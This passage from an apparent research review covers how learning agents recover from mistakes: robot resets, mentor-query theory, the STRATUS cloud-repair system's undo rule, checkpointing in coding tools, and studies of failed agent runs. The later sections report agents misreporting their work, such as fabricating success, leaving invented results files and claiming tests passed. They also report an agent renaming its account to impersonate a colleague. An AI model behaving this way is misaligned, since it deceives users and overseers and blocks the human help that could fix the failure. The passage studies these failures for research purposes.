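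In 3 million steps of training on simulated manipulation tasks, PAINT needed 80 interventions for moving a mug and 124 for inserting a peg, up to 15 times fewer than earlier methods. It needed around 750 for a simulated running robot that could flip onto its back.

Counting interventions leaves out the labelling. The mug task took 1,021 labels as well as the 80 resets, and the peg task took 2,083. A person gives these labels during the reset, so they make each interruption longer without adding more interruptions. A method that needed slightly more resets but no labels might take less of a person's time and still score worse on this measure.

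### Robots in 2026

Xie and colleagues hoped that later work would test their ideas on real robots. *Find Something You Can't Do* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports how often a real robot arm needed help while it practised. The arm started with a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. It practised four pairs of tasks in which each task undoes the other, such as putting a cube into a bowl and taking it out.

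In one six-hour run, the arm made 456 attempts and a person had to rearrange the objects 30 times, or once every 12 minutes on average. The longest stretch without help was 48 minutes. Over five runs, the arm's average success rate rose from 55 to 71.9 percent.

The main difference from the earlier methods is that the robot does not try to restore a starting state. Fang and colleagues argue that restoring objects from arbitrary failures can be harder than the task itself. Instead, after each attempt, a vision-language model identifies from the scene which of the eight tasks are possible, and the system picks one, favouring tasks that the arm has recently done badly. This also changes what counts as recoverable, because the arm can continue from any state in which it can do at least one of the eight tasks. It therefore gets stuck less often than if it had to recreate one particular arrangement.

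Fang and colleagues report that 21 of the 30 interventions came after the arm dropped an object in an awkward position, 7 after objects ended up in arrangements that were hard to separate, and only 2 after an object left the arm's reach. They attribute the failures mainly to arrangements that the training data covered poorly. Most of the interventions therefore probably came at states that the arm's current policy could not leave but a more skilful policy could have. The method also depends on tasks that create starting conditions for one another, which many useful tasks do not.

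In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) propose treating a request for help as an action that carries a penalty, much like the give-up action in planning theory, except that a person actually makes the repair. Their scheduler would weigh the value of each attempt against robot time, wear and interruptions to a person. They have not yet run it on a robot, but have tested two simpler rules on a low-cost arm that moves a cube into a tray and back. Under both rules, the arm called a person if the cube was out of reach. Under one, it also called after two failures in a row, similar to the limit N in *Leave no Trace*.

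The retry limit did not help. The arm needed 0.29 interventions per success with it and 0.14 without it, probably because two failures in a row were poor evidence that the arm was stuck. After failing to place the cube, the arm succeeded on 8 of its next 13 tries, or 62 percent, compared with 60 percent of placing attempts overall. The test covered only five sessions and 51 minutes of robot time. Most of the extra human time under the retry limit came from cubes that the arm had knocked out of reach, which could have happened under either rule.

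With some robots, a person steps in before a failure. In *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance* (2026), an operator takes control when failure is "imminent but still recoverable", such as when a gripper begins to release an object while misaligned with a plate. The human share of recorded steps fell from 15–20 percent early in training to 3 percent or less near the end. *UniIntervene++* (2026) also counts steps under human control. Shares of steps are not comparable with the 6.58 percent of attempts that needed help in the study by Fang and colleagues, because one long takeover counts as a single intervention but covers many steps.

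### Heaven or Hell

A robot that can call for a reset can learn from its mistakes. If some mistakes are permanent and there are no resets, trial and error can fail even in a very small problem. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing indicates which is which. The agent can find out by trying one, but half the time it will then be stuck with low reward. No learning algorithm can guarantee a good result here without further assumptions.

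Plaut and colleagues add a mentor, whom the agent can ask what to do. An earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), examines whether this is enough to keep the agent safe. The agent faces T situations in turn and either acts or asks the mentor in each. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. Multiplying these probabilities gives the agent's chance of getting through all T situations. Its regret is the mentor's chance minus its own. The agent never sees the probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers.

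Their first result is negative. If the number of questions grows more slowly than T, the share of situations the agent asks about shrinks toward zero, and in the worst case its regret approaches 1. This means that the mentor is perfectly safe but the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The only alternative is to keep asking at a rate that doesn't shrink toward zero.

An example with invented numbers shows how the proof works. An agent faces a million situations, each a random point on a line divided into 10,000 equal sections. In every section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000. The safe action varies at random from section to section, so an answer in one section doesn't help the agent in the others. With 1,000 questions, the agent can learn the safe action in at most a tenth of the sections and must guess in the rest.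 It makes about 450,000 wrong choices. Each carries little risk, but together they reduce its chance of avoiding catastrophe to roughly e^(−450,000/40,000), or 1 in 77,000.

The second result in the 2024 paper covers mentors whose policy, unlike the one in this example, has a pattern to learn. It assumes that the agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and that an agent could learn this class in an ordinary setting where mistakes do no lasting harm. Both the regret and the share of situations in which the agent asks the mentor then approach zero as T grows.

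The algorithm keeps a set of candidate policies, gives more weight to those that have agreed with the mentor, and uses them to propose an action. It then checks whether the mentor has chosen the same action in a similar situation. If so, the agent takes the action; otherwise, it asks the mentor. It also occasionally asks at random to keep the weights up to date. Learning the mentor's policy limits the number of mistakes, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits how bad each one can be.

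### Earning reward without resets

An agent can often avoid catastrophe by doing nothing useful. The 2024 paper leaves open whether an agent can also earn high reward when its actions have permanent effects and it has only one attempt. The 2025 paper proves that it can, without resets and even in environments with infinitely many states. Regret is now the mentor's total reward minus the agent's. Both regret and the number of questions grow more slowly than the number of steps T, so the agent comes close to the mentor's average reward while asking less and less often.

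The proof relies on several assumptions. The most important is local generalization, the ability to transfer knowledge between similar states. Let π_m be the mentor's policy and P(s, a) the distribution of next states after action a in state s. For some constant L and any two states s and s′, the assumption is:

‖P(s, π_m(s)) − P(s, π_m(s′))‖ ≤ L ‖s − s′‖

The left side compares two actions in state s, the mentor's own choice there and the choice the mentor would make in s′. It uses total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any set of outcomes. If the states are close, taking the action from s′ in s must lead to nearly the same results. Plaut and colleagues give the example of X-rays with spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres, which usually call for similar treatment. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 millimetres, a state description that recorded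 only size would violate the assumption, and the description would have to change to set the two spots further apart.

The agent must also be able to see the whole state and measure exactly how far it is from the states it has asked about. As before, it must know a class of policies that contains the mentor's. This class must be simple enough to learn, as judged by its Littlestone dimension or its VC dimension, two standard measures of complexity. VC dimension is the less demanding measure, but using it also requires that the environment not concentrate too much probability on a few states. The mentor does not have to be optimal, but the guarantee is only that the agent will do nearly as well as the mentor, so the agent will be reckless if the mentor is.

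The number of questions can be very large even if it grows more slowly than T. If n numbers describe a state, the bound on the number of questions grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring constant factors, the bound for n = 2 and a million steps is 100,000 questions, or one every ten steps. For n = 10, the bound falls to one question every ten steps only after 10^22 steps. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it may ask so many questions and partly because reliably recognising unfamiliar states is an unsolved problem. They suggest that collecting examples beforehand could greatly reduce the number of questions.

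### How an agent in Hell can score well

Whether an algorithm appears to succeed in such an environment depends on how researchers define regret. Some definitions compare the agent with a reference policy in the states the agent reaches. Plaut and colleagues point out that once an agent has made the worst possible mistake and entered Hell, it does perfectly by this standard, because all actions there are equally bad and the reference policy could do no better.

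Their own definition runs the mentor separately from the same starting state. If Heaven pays 1 per step and Hell pays 0, an agent that goes to Hell while the mentor goes to Heaven has a regret of T − 1, almost the maximum. To prove their result, they split this regret into two parts. Here s_t and a_t are the agent's state and action at step t, s_t^m is the mentor's state, and r is the reward:

State-based regret = E[ Σ r(s_t^m, π_m(s_t^m)) − Σ r(s_t, π_m(s_t)) ]

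Action-based regret = E[ Σ r(s_t, π_m(s_t)) − Σ r(s_t, a_t) ]

State-based regret is the agent's loss from being in worse states than the mentor, and action-based regret is its loss from choosing worse actions in its own states. The lenient definitions measure only something like the action-based part. In Heaven or Hell, the whole loss of T − 1 is state-based, so these definitions leave it out.

Robot-learning researchers can miss damage in a similar way when they test a finished policy from fresh starting states, as in the table of EARL results. A robot that ruined its workspace during training can still score well. Sharma and colleagues also average the reward an agent collects over its whole training, so time spent stuck lowers the score. They recommend this second test for agents that must learn on the job.

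### What repair and advice change

Heaven or Hell also shows how a reset differs from advice. In the table, the agent's goal is to reach Heaven. Without advice, it chooses its first action at random. After a reset, it remembers what happened and tries the other action.

| Help available | Is Hell a dead end? | Chance that the agent reaches Heaven | Average amount of help |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 0.5 | None |
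| Reset from Hell | No | 1 | 0.5 resets |
| Advice at the start | Yes | 1 | 1 question |

The reset adds a way out of Hell, so P* there rises from 0 to 1. Advice makes the agent less likely to enter Hell but leaves P* there at 0, because every action the mentor could recommend there is equally useless. At the start, P* is 1 in every row, because the best policy chooses the right action whether or not the agent knows which one that is. If the model allowed only policies based on what the agent can observe, advice would raise the agent's best chance at the start from 0.5 to 1 but leave it at 0 in Hell.

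Counting dead ends therefore shows the benefit of resets but not of advice. To see the benefit of advice, a modeller has to measure how often the agent enters dead ends. That rate can mislead in the other direction when resets take little effort, as in the earlier choice between the fast and careful actions.

Resets and advice also place different demands on the people who provide them. A person who provides resets is needed only after something goes wrong, but must then be able to repair it. A mentor only has to know what to do, but must answer many questions about situations in which the agent would have done no harm. The mentor must also remain available. In the guarantee by Plaut and colleagues, the agent asks less and less often, but it may still meet an unfamiliar state at any time.

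The choice between resets after a mistake and advice before it often depends on how much harm the first mistake would do. Eysenbach and colleagues note that their agent cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state, or a similar one, and needed a manual reset. This is acceptable when the mistake leaves a puck outside the workspace, but not for a surgical robot, which Plaut and colleagues give as an example of a system that should not learn by trying everything.

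## Cloud-repair and coding agents: who is allowed to undo

A robot that knocks a cube off a table usually needs a person to put it back. In software, a command can often undo a mistake in seconds, so recovery depends largely on who may run that command. Some designs let the agents run it, while most coding tools leave it to the user. The same language model can therefore be unable to recover from a mistake in one design but able to in another.

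### A cloud-repair system that undoes its own work

A large online service consists of many programs running on many machines, and some part is often failing. Site reliability engineers watch for failures, locate the faulty part and get the service working again. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of language-model agents that does this without human intervention.

STRATUS has four agents. A detection agent notices failures and a diagnosis agent looks for their causes, and neither can change anything. A mitigation agent plans a repair and carries it out. An undo agent reverses repairs that go wrong. Ordinary program code, not a language model, decides which agent runs next.

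The system keeps a list of the mitigation agent's changes, and the undo agent works backwards through it, restoring each affected part to how it was. Chen and colleagues call the undo agent "arguably not intelligent", but keep it separate so that they can later let a language model choose which changes to undo.

To decide whether a repair went wrong, the system needs a measure of how bad things are. In any state s, the severity is:

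μ(s) = w₁A + w₂V + w₃L

A is the number of active alerts, V is the number of broken service agreements (promises to customers about things like speed), and L is the number of unhealthy machines. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive. If the whole system is down, the severity is infinite.

### Transactional No-Regression

The safety rule in STRATUS, Transactional No-Regression, treats each repair attempt as a transaction, a group of commands that the system either keeps or cancels as a whole. An attempt has three steps:

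1. The mitigation agent records the current state, s_pre.
2. It runs its commands in order, up to a limit of 20, and reaches a new state, s_post.
3. It keeps the result if the system is still running and μ(s_post) ≤ μ(s_pre). Otherwise, it tells the undo agent to restore s_pre.

Severity may rise during an attempt. In one of the paper's examples, the mitigation agent shuts a service down, upgrades it and starts it again. Severity climbs from 15 to 22 and then falls to 11, so the agent keeps the upgrade. In another example, the new version is faulty. Severity climbs from 15 to 24 and then to 30, and the undo agent brings it back to 15.

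The rule guarantees that severity between attempts never exceeds b, its level when the detection agent first noticed the failure. The proof is by induction. Severity starts at b, and reading the system does not change it. If the system keeps an attempt, severity is no higher than before the attempt, and cancelling an attempt restores the earlier level.

This proof assumes that only one agent at a time may change the system, that each attempt has a maximum length, and that an undo restores the earlier state exactly. Chen and colleagues enforce the third assumption partly by limiting the mitigation agent to actions that can be undone. The system moves files to a backup volume instead of deleting them, and it rejects commands such as deleting a namespace (a named group of resources).

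Removing commands cannot raise the best chance of success from any state. These agents cannot recover from a fault that only a forbidden command would fix, but the restriction also keeps them out of many states they could not recover from.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo is hard to achieve. An application's own data and its interactions with outside systems may need compensating actions instead, and the blocking rules may miss some destructive commands. The assumption of perfect undo is most demanding after a crash, because the undo must then work while the whole system is unavailable.

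The guarantee also leaves out some things a customer would care about, because it applies only to the states that other agents see between attempts. While a service is down for an upgrade, customers' requests may fail, and undoing the change later does not fulfill them. The severity score also does not count damage that triggers no alert, breaks no agreement and leaves every machine healthy. Chen and colleagues warn that such hidden side effects can build up when a system has no undo. But under their rule, if a repair clears the original alert and quietly misconfigures something else, the system keeps both the repair and the misconfiguration.

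### Tests with and without undo

AIOpsLab and ITBench are benchmarks that put faults into a running cloud service and ask agents to repair them. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the language model, STRATUS solved 69.2 percent of the repair problems in AIOpsLab, compared with 46.2 percent for the best competing agent. In ITBench it solved 50 percent, compared with 9.2 percent. With the weaker models that were compared, it solved at least 1.5 times as many problems. On AIOpsLab, STRATUS took about 3.6 times as long as the best competitor and cost about four times as much, partly because it made repeated attempts.

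The competing agents differ from STRATUS in many ways, so these results do not show how much undo contributed. To find out, Chen and colleagues ran STRATUS with parts removed. In the version without undo, each new attempt started from whatever state the last one had left.

| Version of STRATUS | AIOpsLab problems solved | ITBench problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 9 of 13 | 9 of 18 |
| Repeated attempts without undo | 3 of 13 | 9 of 18 |
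| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 2 of 18 |

On AIOpsLab, repeated attempts alone solved one more problem than a single attempt, and adding undo solved another six. On ITBench, undo did not change the number solved. In eight ITBench problems, restarting the failing programs made the fault disappear because the part of the benchmark that caused it did not recognise the restarted programs. An agent that can succeed by restarting programs has little to undo. Chen and colleagues note that restarting may not fix real failures.

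Thirteen problems are a small sample, and the AIOpsLab result also depends on the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is. The complete system solved 69.2 percent at a temperature of zero and between 33.3 and 56.4 percent at four higher settings. Even the lowest of these is above the 23.1 percent that STRATUS solved without undo, but by a much smaller margin.

### What newer benchmarks add

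Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), several of whom had also worked on STRATUS, built *SREGym*, a harder benchmark of 90 problems. They used it to compare STRATUS with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running both on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They ran each problem with and without noise, meaning brief disturbances unrelated to the fault, such as another program restarting. The table shows the percentage of repairs that succeeded.

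| Problems | STRATUS | Claude Code | STRATUS with noise | Claude Code with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From AIOpsLab and ITBench (34) | 83.3 | 71.6 | 68.6 | 73.5 |
| New but similar (43) | 80.6 | 79.1 | 64.3 | 78.3 |
| New kinds of failure (13) | 59.0 | 74.4 | 30.8 | 76.9 |
| All (90) | 78.5 | 75.6 | 61.1 | 76.3 |

Clark and colleagues attribute STRATUS's high score in the tests without noise to its ability to undo and try again. But its lead is only three points, and most of that comes from problems from the older benchmarks. Claude Code came close even though its own checkpoints save files and cannot restore a cloud service. Claude Code also did better than STRATUS on new kinds of failure and on every group of problems with noise.

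One reason may be that STRATUS made fewer repair attempts when there was noise. When its first diagnosis was wrong, it averaged 3.82 attempts without noise but only 1.61 with it. Clark and colleagues found that it often ran out of time when there was noise, and an undo is of little use without time for another attempt. Noise could also interfere with the safety rule, because an unrelated alert raises the severity score and might lead the system to cancel a good repair. A disturbance that changes the service also acts much like a second agent making changes, which the rule assumes cannot happen. The results do not show how much either problem mattered.

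*ANI-Gamut* (Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues, 2026), a pilot study of computer networks, comes closer to changing only the design. It kept the model, the tasks and the agent's budget fixed and varied the interface through which the agent acted. On a task that required five changes to a live network, the agent failed in all six runs when it had an unrestricted command-line shell. It succeeded in all six runs with an interface that accepted a structured request, checked the result and rolled back automatically if something went wrong.

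An intermediate interface, which limited the agent's commands and let it roll back to a snapshot, did only slightly better than the shell on a simpler task, succeeding in 7 of 20 runs compared with the shell's 4. The pilot is good evidence that the interface matters but weak evidence about undo. Bracciale and colleagues say that it cannot separate the effect of rollback from that of the structured requests and the other differences. No run damaged an existing service, so the failures were unfinished jobs rather than irreparable harm.

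### Undo in the user's hands

Coding tools save checkpoints too, but their makers usually give the restore command to the user. According to Anthropic, Claude Code creates a checkpoint with each user prompt. The user can later run /rewind, choose an earlier prompt, and restore the files, the conversation or both.

The checkpoints track only the edits the agent makes with its file-editing tools. If it changes or deletes a file with a shell command, rewinding does not restore the file. Rewinding also misses most edits by subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts), most changes made outside the session, and files reached through certain kinds of link. Claude Code keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session. By default, it deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one, so a state can become unrecoverable just because time has passed.

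Cursor, a coding tool, works similarly. According to Cursor, it automatically saves snapshots, called checkpoints, of the agent's changes on the user's machine but does not track the user's manual edits. The user restores a checkpoint by clicking a button. A reply in a 2026 forum thread, *Cursor 3*, confirms that checkpoints work the same way in the newer version.

Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, saves more. According to Google's *Checkpointing*, when the user approves a tool that modifies files, Gemini CLI first saves all the project's files, the conversation and the agent's pending action. The user can return to that state with /restore. Because the snapshot includes every project file, restoring it can also undo damage that a shell command later does inside the project. But the feature is off by default.

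In Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, a checkpoint restores the workspace and the chat history (GitHub, 2025). The editor also lists the agent's pending edits so the user can keep or undo each one. Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes* warns that this list leaves out changes made by terminal commands and scripts.

| Tool | What it saves | Known gaps | Who restores |
|---|---|---|---|
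| Claude Code | Files that the agent edits with its editing tools; the conversation | Shell commands, most subagent edits, linked files | The user |
| Cursor | The agent's code changes | Manual edits | The user |
| Gemini CLI | All project files, the conversation and the next action | Files outside the project; off by default | The user |
| Visual Studio Code | The workspace and chat history; a list of pending edits | The list omits terminal commands and scripts | The user |

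The gap for shell commands is a design choice. Cline, another coding agent, saves the project's files after every tool use, including commands. Hermes Agent, from Nous Research, takes a snapshot before destructive commands such as rm, which deletes files.

Changes on remote services are harder to undo, because restoring local files does not restore a remote database. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* describes one exception. Replit hosts the programs its agent builds, and its checkpoints include connected databases, which the user can choose to restore along with the code. Cline promises that with checkpoints the cost of a mistake "drops to nearly zero", but if a tool saves only files, this can be true only of mistakes that affect nothing else.

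Leaving the decision to undo with the user makes sense because the user knows which changes are worth keeping, and an agent that was wrong about an edit may also be wrong about whether to undo it.

But a person has to be there to decide. Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents on top of Claude Code, offers a third arrangement, in which a developer writes a program that rewinds the files automatically when, for example, a check fails. Neither the model nor a person chooses to undo at that moment. In the formal model, this rule is part of the environment, like the colleague who might notice that a folder is missing. If the modeller counts the developer's program as part of the agent, however, the rule becomes one of the agent's own tools.

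### What the agent remembers after a rollback

In the Heaven or Hell example, a reset helped because the agent remembered which action had gone wrong. If a Claude Code user restores both the files and the conversation, the model loses its record of the mistake and may repeat it. Restoring only the files, as the SDK's rewind always does, keeps the record. Gemini CLI restores the earlier conversation and proposes the original action again, but the user can change or ignore it.

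STRATUS carries the agents' reflections on a failed attempt into the next one. These reflections don't change whether a state is a dead end, but they can greatly affect whether a real agent recovers from a state that isn't.

### A revert that the agent can run itself

Version control differs from these checkpoints because an agent with shell access can run Git commands without asking the user, unless the tool's permission settings prevent it. The agent can find the last good version of a file in the project's history and copy it back, or reverse a whole commit, but neither method recovers uncommitted work.

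Checkpoints and commits therefore protect against different mistakes. If the coding agent deleted the folder of measurements with a shell command, Claude Code's rewind would not restore the folder, but Git could if someone had committed it. If the agent instead used its editing tool to overwrite a script that the user had written that morning and not yet committed, Git would have no copy, but the user could rewind. Anthropic and Cursor tell users to keep using Git alongside checkpoints.

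The agent can also commit before it tries something risky. In a Cursor forum thread, *First class support for temporary changes*, one commenter calls this far more reliable than checkpoints but adds that "you have to remember to do it". That is only one user's experience, but an agent that routinely commits creates recovery points it can use without help.

Access to Git also brings new ways to lose work. In *Cursor IDE silently runs git stash + git reset HEAD*, Dmitry_Razumovskiy reported that uncommitted changes had vanished during an agent session. According to the reply, the cause was a bug in Cursor's own operations, not the agent or the checkpoints, and the user could probably recover the changes because `git stash` had set them aside instead of deleting them.

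### Is an undo command just another action?

In the formal model, an undo command that the agent can call is an action like any other, since the agent chooses when to use it. If relying on other people's work disqualified an action, a coding agent would have no actions left, because other people also built the shell and the file editor. This answers the objection that the recovery really belongs to whoever built the undo command, pays for the storage and keeps it working.

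A better reason to treat undo differently is that it requires preparation. An agent can edit a file whenever the editor works, but it can restore one only if something saved a copy earlier. When a tool takes snapshots automatically, the agent only does the restoring. An agent that commits its work before a risky change and later restores it has done both the saving and the restoring, so it seems fair to call that recovery its own.

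Another reason is that an undo can be missing without anyone noticing. An agent fails immediately if it has no file editor, but it can work normally without an undo until its first serious mistake. In the forum thread *Restore Checkpoint not an option*, a Cursor user reported a bug after failing to find the restore button. Cloud and background sessions don't have the button by design, according to the reply. Tabnine's coding agent has checkpoints, but they are off by default and depend on Git. If Git is not installed, the agent takes no snapshots and doesn't warn the user.

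The agent often doesn't choose when to undo. In STRATUS, a fixed rule triggers the undo, and in coding tools the user usually does. Of the methods described here, a Git command comes closest to being the agent's own choice. Whether only the user can undo also depends partly on permissions. Anthropic documents a shell command that rewinds files to a given checkpoint, so an agent with shell access and the right identifiers might be able to run it too.

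Whether to count the undo therefore depends on what someone wants to know. A company deciding whether to run an agent on its own systems should count any undo that the agent can call there, once the company has tested that the undo works. Someone describing a model that people will run in many settings should report the undo separately, because some of those settings may not have it.

### The same agent in different designs

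An example with invented numbers shows how much the setting can matter. An agent makes 100 mistakes, 60 with its editing tool and 40 with shell commands. Each destroys a different local file that the agent needs and cannot recreate. Half of the files in each group are in the last commit. No other copies exist except any the design makes, and the user restores a checkpoint whenever one would help.

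| Design | Recoverable with tools | Recoverable with people | Dead ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Git only | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Git, plus checkpoints of the agent's editing-tool changes that the user can restore | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Git, plus checkpoints of all project files that the user can restore | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Every change has an undo that the agent system runs itself | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The second row resembles an interactive Claude Code session, in which the user can restore the 30 uncommitted files that the agent damaged with its editing tool, but not the 20 that it damaged with shell commands. The third row resembles Cline, assuming it had saved each file before the mistake. The last row resembles STRATUS. The model and its mistakes are the same in every row, but the number of dead ends ranges from 0 to 50.

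If the user in the second row goes home and leaves the agent running, the 30 files become unrecoverable until the user returns. Those states are dead ends if the work is due or the snapshots expire before then.

A real agent would probably not make the same mistakes in every design. STRATUS would block some of the commands, and an agent that knew it had no undo might work more carefully. But an agent tuned in a setting with reliable snapshots can do worse when developers move it to one without them. In the earlier choice between a fast and a careful action, the fast one was better only because a restore was available. If the agent keeps choosing the fast action after the move, one attempt in ten ends in a dead end, and the agent may have no way of knowing that anything has changed.

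## Failed agent runs: four ways researchers have labelled them recoverable

Researchers who study recorded runs of real agents have to decide whether an agent could have repaired its mistake, but the log shows only what the agent did. Four studies from 2026 handle this differently. Two look for a repair in the log, one assesses whether a restore would have been enough, and one uses the error message.

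### Looking for a repair

Duan and colleagues looked for a repair within each recorded run. Their definition of self-recovery allows an agent's own rollbacks but no outside assistance. In one of their examples, an agent looking up a flight types the departure airport into the browser's address bar, notices the problem one step later, then reopens the airline's website to continue.

Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every mark. The agents resolved 725 errors, 52 percent of the total. They resolved 172 of these without any visible sign of having noticed them.

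| Model | Tasks | Errors | Share resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Desktop applications and browser | 588 | 45.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Desktop applications and browser | 343 | 65.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Desktop applications and browser | 271 | 60.9% |
| GPT-5 | Websites | 201 | 32.8% |

The low figure for GPT-5 may have little to do with the model, which ran in a different agent program and on different tasks. The other three models shared one set of tasks. On the tasks where all three made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 43.8 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 resolved 64.4 percent and Kimi K2.5 resolved 52.7 percent. The median recovery on these tasks took two steps, although one took 78.

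Resolving an error did not always make the goal reachable. Agents completed the task in 60 percent of the runs where they resolved every error, 18 percent where they resolved only some, and 20.6 percent where they resolved none. The 725 resolved errors are therefore not a count of recoverable states as planning theory defines them.

Duan and colleagues also built a predictor, ReCoF, to help decide when someone should step in. It takes as input the task and up to five steps ending with the error, and predicts whether the agent will resolve the error. They scored it with macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 100. On desktop tasks, ReCoF scored 73.0 to 74.2 for the three models, while the best competing method scored 61.7 to 72.9. ReCoF still missed at least a quarter of the errors that stayed unresolved. Duan and colleagues did not test whether stepping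 in based on its predictions improves results.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, also look for a repair in the log, but they focus on the moment when recovery stops being possible. They studied 1,794 runs of coding agents, of which 1,184 failed. The runs combine seven models with three agent programs on 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench. They describe an unrecoverable error as "only empirically unrecoverable", meaning that they did not see the agent recover from it.

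A language model drafted labels for three points in each failed run, and two people reviewed them. The points are the decisive error, which determined the failure; lock-in, after which no correct recovery follows; and the first visible sign of trouble, if there is one. Half of the failed runs had reached their decisive error by step 7, lock-in by about step 12 and a visible sign by about step 16. The median failed run lasted 27 steps.

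These figures overstate the time usually available for recovery. The median gap within a run between the decisive error and lock-in was one step. There was no gap in 39 percent of failed runs, but in 239 runs it was longer than ten steps.

The annotators also knew how each run ended. When Zhao and colleagues gave a language model only the beginning of a run and asked whether lock-in had already happened, the model detected at most 28.8 percent of the cases where lock-in had occurred.

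Errors were also common in successful runs, and in 71 percent of those runs the agent recovered from at least one. Error signals appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs. But before lock-in, agents responded to at least one signal in 92 percent of successful runs, compared with 37 percent of failed ones. Some agents in the failed runs may therefore have missed a chance to recover.

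### Judging whether a restore would have worked

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems and located the earliest fault that led to each failure. They then judged whether restoring the agents' own state to just before that fault would have been enough to recover the run.

| Would a restore have been enough? | Runs |
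|---|---|
| Yes | 35 |
| No, because the fault lay in the plan, the task brief or a rule about when to stop, so a restore would repeat it | 56 |
| No, because the fault had spread to shared state that a local restore does not reach | 4 |

Claude, Anthropic's language model, made these annotations by reading each run in full. Nobody carried out the restores. Wang and colleagues report no measure of agreement with human annotators, but they did compare 88 of the runs with existing human labels of the decisive mistake. In 59 percent of those runs, Claude placed the fault within one step of the human label. This is some evidence that Claude can find a fault, but it does not test whether a restore would have worked.

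The result also covers a narrow range of damage. The runs involved answering questions and writing programs in closed test environments, and in 92 of the 95 no action touched a shared or outside system. Wang and colleagues describe a run from another collection in which an agent that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for information renamed its own account on the company chat "Alex Turner". Restoring the agent's own state would not have been enough, because the account would still be renamed.

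### Going by the error message

*Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) classifies errors before the agent responds to them. It sorts failed tool calls into four kinds, mainly by the message each call returns.

| Kind of error | Example | Correct next action |
|---|---|---|
| Transient | The service is briefly unavailable | Repeat the call |
| Fixable | A required value is empty | Correct the value and call again |
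| Unrecoverable | Permission denied | Stop and tell the user |
| Ambiguous | A file is missing | Depends on the context |

Their experiments test whether agents act more appropriately when the surrounding software presents the same error differently. Across 13 open models, the presentation often made a large difference. Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped after 95 percent of unrecoverable errors when the software left the error in its usual place. It stopped after 2 percent when the software removed the failed call from the conversation and added a note to the user's earlier message, and after 100 percent when the software kept the failed call and put the same note in a new message after it.

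A smaller test ran a coding agent with two models on six tasks. Each task needed data from a service that refused every request because it required a token. When the software added the note in a new message, the agent made one request and reported the problem in all 12 runs. The table compares this with the runs without the note. The agent never received the real data, so any results file in these runs must have contained invented data.

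| | With the note, both models | Without it, Qwen3-8B | Without it, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the agent reported the problem | 100% | 67% | 50% |
| Average requests to the service | 1 | 7.7 | 3.8 |
| Runs in which the agent wrote a results file | 0% | 33% | 50% |

Not all the reports made without the note were honest. Woo and colleagues read the seven final messages that their keyword search had counted as reports. One agent had claimed that the tests passed, and two others had reported the error but left an invented results file in place. The sample is too small to show how much the note would help elsewhere.

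The agent cannot recover from the permission error on its own, but the state is recoverable with people because a person could supply the token. That recovery begins when the agent tells the user about the error. A user who receives an invented results file has no reason to supply the token. Zhao and colleagues found that agents fabricated success in 26 percent of failed runs, usually starting at or after lock-in.

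Stopping is a good response to a refused permission, but it does not complete the task. Zhang and Liu therefore separate responses that continue the task, such as a retry or a rollback, from those that do not, such as halting or escalating to a person. Test scores can hide this difference. In ToolMaze, another benchmark that Woo and colleagues used, an agent passes a test where a tool has a permanent fault by stopping after reaching that tool.

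An error message can also mislead. In one run that Zhao and colleagues describe, an agent received the message "sudo: not found" and concluded that it lacked permission to create a folder. The message meant only that sudo, a program for running commands with higher privileges, was not installed.

### The same run under all four rules

In this invented run, an agent has to download new measurements from a laboratory server, add them to a table and make the tests pass.

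- At step 3, it mistypes a command and deletes the file that holds its access token.
- At step 4, the server refuses its request because a token is required.
- At step 6, it fills the table with invented measurements so that it can carry on.
- At step 9, it finds a backup of the token file and restores it. The server would now accept a request.
- At step 15, it declares the task finished without replacing the invented measurements, and the tests fail.

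| Rule | Label |
|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | The agent recovered from the deletion but not from inventing measurements |
| Zhao and colleagues | Inventing the measurements was the decisive error, and it was unrecoverable |
| Wang and colleagues | Restoring the state just before the deletion would have been enough |
| Woo and colleagues | The refused request was unrecoverable, and the agent should have told the user |

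The labels differ partly because the rules apply to different moments. The refusal at step 4 counts as unrecoverable because nothing in the message suggests a backup, yet the agent regained access by itself five steps later. The invented measurements count as unrecoverable because the agent never replaced them, although by step 15 it had a valid token and a working server and needed only to download the real data.

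The answer changes again if the question is whether the goal was still reachable. The state after step 4 is recoverable with tools, since the agent can restore the backup. The state at step 15 is recoverable by the agent alone, provided the agent is allowed to keep working. Without the backup, both states would be recoverable only with people, because someone would have to issue the agent a new token.

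### Why a failed run does not prove a dead end

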